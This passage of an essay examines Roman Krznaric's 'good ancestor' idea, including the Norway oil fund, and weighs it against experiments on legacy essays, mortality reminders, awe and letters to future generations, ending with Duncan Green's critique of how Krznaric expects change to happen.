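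He largely uses it this way in practice. When he speaks to British MPs, he finds that those on the left, right and centre all understand the wish to leave something behind. He and one famous investor had little in common politically, but they got on well when discussing Victorian sewers. He told the environmental news site Grist that the language of legacy seems to motivate people from very different backgrounds. Experiments on legacy motives can test whether he is right.

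Wanting to be remembered can still distort how someone tries to help future generations. It gives them a reason to build a gallery rather than a drain, or to plant a tree in front of the cameras and leave the watering to others. Krznaric's everyday advice avoids this because it applies to small acts that nobody will remember. He suggests asking yourself each morning how you can be a good ancestor today, and gives the example of putting back a packet of green beans flown in from Kenya.

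Some people who like the phrase "good ancestor" have given up on being remembered. Lindsay Campbell of New York, a contributor to *What does it mean to be a good ancestor* (Bouyer, Bueno and colleagues), writes that she cannot control her legacy and may have to be at peace with "just being an ancestor". The Sunwords blog post *What's your legacy going to be?* says that we are not really remembered and that our only legacy is how well we live.

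A small change to the slogan would meet most of these objections. We could try to deserve to be remembered well, rather than try to be remembered well, by acting so that future people would thank us if they knew what we had done. This keeps the imagined audience that makes the birthday exercise effective, and it includes the men who dug the sewers. Krznaric told the FUTURES Podcast that "legacy" comes from the Latin word for an envoy and that we should be messengers to future generations. The revised slogan fits that idea, since a messenger matters because of the message.

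### Whose ancestor?

Even a legacy that deserves thanks from some future people can be too narrow. Krznaric's example is Norway, which saves money for later generations in a sovereign wealth fund and funded the Svalbard seed vault, which holds over a million seeds in Arctic rock and is meant to last a thousand years. But he told Darmody in 2020 that Norwegians are "drugs dealers" whose drug is oil and gas. He said Britain was getting a third of its gas from them. He thinks Norway cares only about future people inside its own borders, and fails even them, because climate change will reach Norway too and the fund will have to pay for the damage.

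That charge does not fit the seed vault, which protects crops for the whole world. It fits the fund better, because the fund is a familial legacy on the scale of a nation. Norwegians in 2100 may well be grateful for the fund, while people elsewhere who lose their homes to rising seas may never have heard of it, even though the fuel that paid for it helped raise the water. A country's descendants can therefore remember it well even if it seriously harmed other people's descendants. To see what is wrong, we have to ask who is harmed, which is a question about justice.

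Krznaric's answer is to "universalise the idea of the good ancestor". He wants people to ask who they are being an ancestor for, and to answer as broadly as they can. He recommends the birthday exercise for this, but a Norwegian father could imagine his daughter at ninety, comfortable and well cared for, and feel pleased about the fund. The exercise would work better if it also had him imagine a guest asking where the fund's money came from.

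A broad answer also has to include strangers who are alive now. Krznaric sent the manuscript of his book to a friend who runs a large children's rights organisation. The friend disliked being told to think a hundred years ahead when, he said, 150 million children were suffering from malnutrition. Krznaric replied that he wanted to stop ignoring the children of the next century, not to put them first. He added that the two causes overlap, since money spent on education today pays off decades later. The friend's organisation later quoted the book in a report on investing in children.

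## Does thinking about deep time or legacy change what people do?

Krznaric believes that most people already want to leave a legacy and only need to direct that wish well. He told the FUTURES Podcast that half a century of psychology research shows people start to worry about their legacy between about 35 and 50. Even a famous investor who disagreed with him about capitalism, though he shared his interest in sewers, admired the nineteenth-century philanthropists who paid for railways.

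The legacy mindset resembles what psychologists call "generativity". The psychoanalyst Erik Erikson used the word in 1950 for an adult's concern to guide the next generation, which he considered the main task of middle age. A generative person need not want to be remembered. For example, a teacher can care a great deal about her pupils and not mind if they forget her name.

Even if Krznaric is right about midlife, people's common wish to leave a legacy may not change their behavior much. A man of fifty can worry about his legacy, leave the house to his children and feel that he has done enough. The useful evidence comes from experiments in which researchers prompt people to think about their legacy and then observe what they do with their money or time.

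### Six minutes of writing

In *How Will I Be Remembered?*, Zaval, Markowitz and Weber (2015) first surveyed 245 Americans. They measured each person's legacy motive, the wish to have a lasting effect on others after one's death, and offered everyone a chance to give part of a possible $10 bonus to an environmental charity. The quarter with the strongest motives gave $3.41 on average, compared with $1.75 for the quarter with the weakest. But generous people may simply care more about their legacies, so the researchers then ran an experiment with 312 other people. One group spent about six and a half minutes writing an essay about what they wanted future generations to remember them for, while the other group wrote nothing.

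| Measure | No essay | Legacy essay | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change and a duty to act (1 to 7) | 5.11 | 5.39 | 0.23 |
| Intention to act in the next month (1 to 6) | 2.73 | 3.05 | 0.36 |
| Donation from a possible $10 | $2.31 | $3.34 | 0.34 |

The effect size is the gap between the groups divided by the typical spread of answers within them. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. An extra dollar is a rise of about 45 per cent, which is a large increase for six minutes of writing. But the bonus was a lottery prize, so people were giving away money they would probably never receive.

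The comparison group is a bigger weakness. Its members wrote nothing, so the extra dollar could come from any exercise that makes people think of themselves as good. The instructions also told the essay writers to consider how they would have a positive impact, for example by teaching skills, so the task mixed the wish to be remembered with the wish to do good. The researchers checked whether stronger legacy motives explained the larger donations, but the results were inconclusive.

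Paek, Goya-Tocchetto and Wade-Benzoni (2025), in *The Andrew Carnegie Effect*, dealt with the first problem by giving some of the comparison groups a writing task too. In one study, 1,524 parents divided an imaginary $100,000 between their grandchildren's college fees, an inheritance for their children, cancer research and scholarships. Beforehand, one group wrote about the lasting impact they wanted to have on future generations, a second wrote about how aware they were of other people's opinions of them, a third wrote about their future selves, and a fourth wrote nothing. The legacy group favoured the research and the scholarships more than the other groups did, according to the British Psychological Society's *Could reminding the rich of their legacy encourage charitable giving?* (2024).

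This is the closest any of the experiments come to Krznaric's hope that people who think of legacy as something for their family can learn to think of it as something for strangers. In a second study, the legacy writers were also more likely to say that future generations deserved the same moral consideration as their loved ones.

In a third study, 486 people could make a real pledge to a charity. Of those who had written about their legacy, 23 per cent pledged, against 15 per cent of the rest. That is one extra pledge for every twelve or thirteen people who did the writing, and a pledge is not yet a donation. In the last study, people chose between giving a $1 bonus to charity and putting it towards their children's future. Legacy writers again leaned towards charity, but only a dollar was at stake.

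The four studies had 3,656 participants in total, and the researchers registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards. Manne (2023) reports that Goya-Tocchetto describes the effect as small to medium. So the direction of the effect looks fairly solid, but it is much less clear what would happen with an actual estate worth $100,000, or with the very rich, whom Krznaric is keen to persuade and who were not the people studied.

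We also don't know which strangers benefit from a legacy motive. *Ingroup favoritism and outgroup derogation in intergenerational cooperation* points out that people often picture future people as members of their own group, so the motive might make them kinder only to their own side's descendants. Krznaric objects to Norway's oil fund for this reason. Donations to cancer research and scholarships don't test for this bias, because donors can imagine both helping people much like themselves. The paper also distinguishes the wish for a good reputation from the wish to have a good effect, and says that nobody yet knows which does more for cooperation between generations. Each of the two endings of Krznaric's ninetieth-birthday exercise appeals to one of these wishes, so comparing them would make a good experiment.

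### Does it help to think about death?

Kimberly Wade-Benzoni, a management professor at Duke University who later worked on the Carnegie studies, suspected that a mortality reminder, a task that makes people think of their own death, would bring out the legacy motive. She and her colleagues tested this in experiments published in *It's Only a Matter of Time* (2012).

In one experiment, participants entered a lottery for $1,000 after some had read a newspaper story about an airline passenger who died in a freak accident and others had read something neutral. All of them could promise part of any winnings to a charity for poor communities. The researchers told some participants that the money would help people now and others that it would help people later. People usually give less to future recipients than to present ones, but participants who had read about the death promised more to the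 charity that would help later.

In a second experiment, participants played the vice-president of an energy company that had discovered a cheap new source of energy. They decided how much the company should use now and how much to leave to others. Those who had been thinking about death left more for future users, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Reminders of Mortality Increase Concern for Environmental Legacy*. They also left more when they felt connected to the people who would get it. This complicates Krznaric's case, because his "universal strangers" are the people we feel least connected to.

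The larger worry is that mortality reminders in general may not have the effects claimed for them. The research on them draws on terror management theory, which holds that people cope with the fear of death by clinging to things that will outlast them, such as their nation or their good name. *The Influence of Psychological Ownership of Nature and Legacy Motivation* still traces the legacy motive back to this theory. But Many Labs 4, a project with over 2,000 participants in 21 laboratories, repeated a classic 1994 experiment in which thinking about death had made people defend their worldview more strongly. The average effect was 0.07, with a margin of error from −0.03 to 0.17, so the true effect may well be zero.

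Many Labs 4 did not test generosity to future people, so it doesn't refute Wade-Benzoni, but it does make her starting point less secure. Treger, Benau and Timko (2023) describe further failures to replicate in *Not so terrifying after all?*. *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures* comes closer to legacy because it measured helpfulness to others as well as patriotism, first with 101 Norwegians in a laboratory and then with 784 Americans online. Reminders of death do seem to bring thoughts of death to mind, as they did in a *Registered Replication Report* from 22 laboratories with 3,447 participants, but the expected effects on what people then do have repeatedly failed to appear.

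*The Impact of Mortality Salience on Intergenerational Altruism* reports an experiment that asked participants directly about future generations after some had thought about death, some had written about a typical trip to the grocery shop and some had thought about a visit to the dentist. Those who thought about death were more likely than the grocery group to put the needs of future generations first, but not significantly more likely than the dentist group, so any unpleasant thought may have the same effect. The group that thought about death also rated the social aims among the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals as less important than both other groups did, which seems at odds with greater concern for future generations.

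None of this should be much of a problem for Krznaric. The writing tasks worked without mentioning death, and his own exercise alludes to the participant's death only through a photograph on a table at a cheerful party.

### A letter to the future in 63 countries

The biggest test so far compared eleven ways of encouraging people to act on climate change, with 59,440 participants in 63 countries. Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) report it in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*. One of those colleagues was Markowitz, who helped design the legacy essay experiment. For one of the eleven approaches, participants wrote a letter to a member of a future generation. A comparison group read a passage from a literary text instead.

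Of all the methods, the letter raised support for policies such as carbon taxes the most, but only by 2.6 points on a scale of 0 to 100. There were enough participants for the researchers to be confident that the rise was between 2.0 and 3.2 points. The gains from all the methods came mostly from people who were not already climate sceptics.

The researchers then gave participants a tedious, optional task of up to eight pages of numbers, in which they picked out those with an even first digit and an odd second digit. For every page a participant finished, the team paid for a real tree. Participants earned 333,333 trees, or about 5.6 per person. None of the eleven methods led people to plant more trees than the comparison group, and the letter writers appeared to plant fewer.

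An innocent explanation is that the letter took a long time to write, and people may have had no patience left for the numbers. When the researchers adjusted for the time each method took, five of the eleven did seem to increase planting, but the letter was not among them.

This result needn't contradict the legacy essay experiment, where people gave 45 per cent more, because the two experiments asked for different things. Giving away part of a lottery prize takes a second, whereas the trees required several minutes of boring work. Together, the results suggest that thinking about future people shifts opinions a little and makes people slightly more generous when giving is easy, but doesn't make them work harder.

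Krznaric could fairly answer that opinions are what he needs to change. A carbon tax would do far more for the people of 2100 than a few extra trees per volunteer, and governments find it easier to pass one when voters support it. But in follow-up experiments, Zaval and colleagues found signs that the legacy motive changes behaviour only when people feel they have some control over the outcome. Someone who thinks their vote makes no difference may write a letter to the future and do nothing more.

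### Feeling small and behaving well

Deep-time humility needs a different kind of evidence than the legacy mindset does, because it involves feeling small rather than important to posterity. The closest research is on awe, the emotion people feel when they encounter something so vast that they have to revise their picture of the world. Psychologists call the feeling of smallness that often comes with awe the "small self."

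In 2015 the psychologist Paul Piff and his colleagues argued from five studies that awe can make people behave better towards others. In one, 75 people recalled an experience of awe, an experience of pride or an ordinary event, and those who recalled awe made more ethical decisions afterwards. In another, people who looked up at tall trees were more helpful when someone dropped some pens, and felt less entitled, than people who looked up at a campus building. If Piff and his colleagues are right, feeling small may lead people to show restraint, even though Krznaric's argument from smallness to restraint is weak.

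The idea that feeling small makes people more helpful has not held up well. Graziosi, Chirico and colleagues (2026), in *A series of replication attempts of experimental awe-induction effects*, showed 625 people a four-minute film of Yosemite National Park, some comic footage of animals, or an old interview about architecture. The Yosemite film did make people feel small. Its viewers scored 4.03 out of 7 on a measure of that feeling, against about 2.6 for the other groups. But the three groups scored almost the same on a questionnaire about helping other people (3.24, 3.24 and 3.21).

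That questionnaire was unlikely to detect an effect, because it asks about a person's general habits, which four minutes of mountain scenery would hardly change. The team's repeat of the study about recalling awe is stronger evidence. It used the original researchers' materials and 188 people instead of 75. The people who recalled awe felt plenty of it, but their decisions were no more ethical than those of the other participants.

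They also tried virtual reality. Students floated above the building they were sitting in, then rose until they could see the city, the country and finally the whole Earth. The students felt awe, but they scored 42.4 on a measure of their moral circle, or how widely they extended their concern, compared with 42.7 for students who had spent the time in a dull white virtual living room. With only 91 students in all, the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

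*Awe promotes moral expansiveness via the small-self* is more optimistic, arguing that awe widens people's concern for others by making them feel small. It also mentions research in which threatening kinds of awe made people with low self-esteem less generous. So both reactions that philosophers have predicted, humility and indifference, have some support. But people in the experiments by Graziosi and colleagues usually showed neither. They felt small and then carried on as before, much as Nagel said they would.

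All these experiments used mountains, trees or the Earth from space. Deep time is harder to show, and a diagram of 4.5 billion years may well produce less awe than a film of Yosemite. Krznaric's complaint that two centuries of deep-time art have not overcome the influence of the factory clock fits these results fairly well.

### When a short effect is enough

These experiments all test a brief feeling, whereas Krznaric recommends a lasting outlook. Zaval and colleagues still detected a stronger legacy motive almost ten minutes after the essay, but they left how long the effect on people's decisions lasts to later research. A four-minute film is too little reason to reject deep-time humility, as is a six-minute essay to accept the legacy mindset. A proper test would be very hard to run, because researchers can't randomly assign people to spend twenty years looking after a chalk horse, and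 those who choose to do so probably already cared about the distant past and future.

But an effect that lasts only ten minutes can still matter if people make a decision in that time, such as whom to name in a will. A solicitor could ask clients how they would like to affect future generations just before asking who should get their money. If the question prompted a client to leave money to a charity, the charity would still receive the bequest even if the effect wore off later that day.

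Krznaric told the FUTURES Podcast about a Japanese movement called Future Design, which uses the same principle in local government. Towns invite residents to help draw up plans, then split the residents into two groups. One group speaks as citizens of today, while the other puts on green ceremonial kimonos and imagines living in 2060. He says the people in kimonos come up with much more radical plans for the environment, health care and education. They may partly be playing the role the organisers gave them, and they give up nothing by proposing radical plans for 2060. Still, having people draw up plans while they are in this state of mind seems better than hoping it lasts.

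### Who is "we"?

Even if the exercises worked and millions of people came to think like good ancestors, elections and quarterly profits would still encourage short-term thinking. Green (2020), in *How to be a Good Ancestor*, a review on an Oxfam blog, asks who Krznaric means when he writes about how "we" can redesign our political and economic systems, how these people would take power, and what they would do when they disagreed about the best way to be a good ancestor. Green is a friendly critic. He says that Krznaric's 2008 paper *How Change Happens* got him thinking about that subject, and he later borrowed its title for his own book. Krznaric's earlier work on how change happens makes it stranger that his newer book covers so little of it.

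Green's sharpest criticism is that Krznaric didn't pursue evidence he already had. *The Good Ancestor* uses an Intergenerational Solidarity Index, which scores countries on how well they provide for later generations, and identifies some democracies that do well. Green wanted to know how those countries had managed it, what compromises they made and who opposed them. Krznaric moves on to his own proposals instead, and Green finds the experiments behind them, such as citizens' assemblies, hopeful but rather small.

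Krznaric had given a partial answer on the FUTURES Podcast before the review came out. He thinks societies first change their stories about progress and human nature, and then "you can build new institutions on top of them". He also asks for patience. British women formed their first organisation to campaign for the vote in 1867, and it took them more than fifty years to win it. He points out that people can live through big changes without noticing them, as Adam Smith did at the start of the Industrial Revolution.

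The comparison with Adam Smith doesn't help, because an invisible transformation can't be distinguished from no transformation. The campaign for the vote is a better example, but it supports Green at least as much as Krznaric. The women who campaigned changed how people thought, but they also had an organisation and persisted for half a century. Unlike "Be a good ancestor", their single demand was something Parliament could grant.

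Krznaric does make demands that are specific enough to campaign for. He wants to replace the House of Lords with a citizens' assembly on the Japanese model, and to start by removing the 92 hereditary peers who sat there in 2020. However, the politicians who would have to vote for this are the ones he describes as unable to see past the next tweet.

Green had once made similar complaints about *Doughnut Economics*, by the economist Kate Raworth, Krznaric's partner. He dropped them because she founded an organisation, the Doughnut Economics Action Lab, and got cities such as Amsterdam to adopt her model. Green ended his list of doubts by saying he looked forward to a Good Ancestor Lab.
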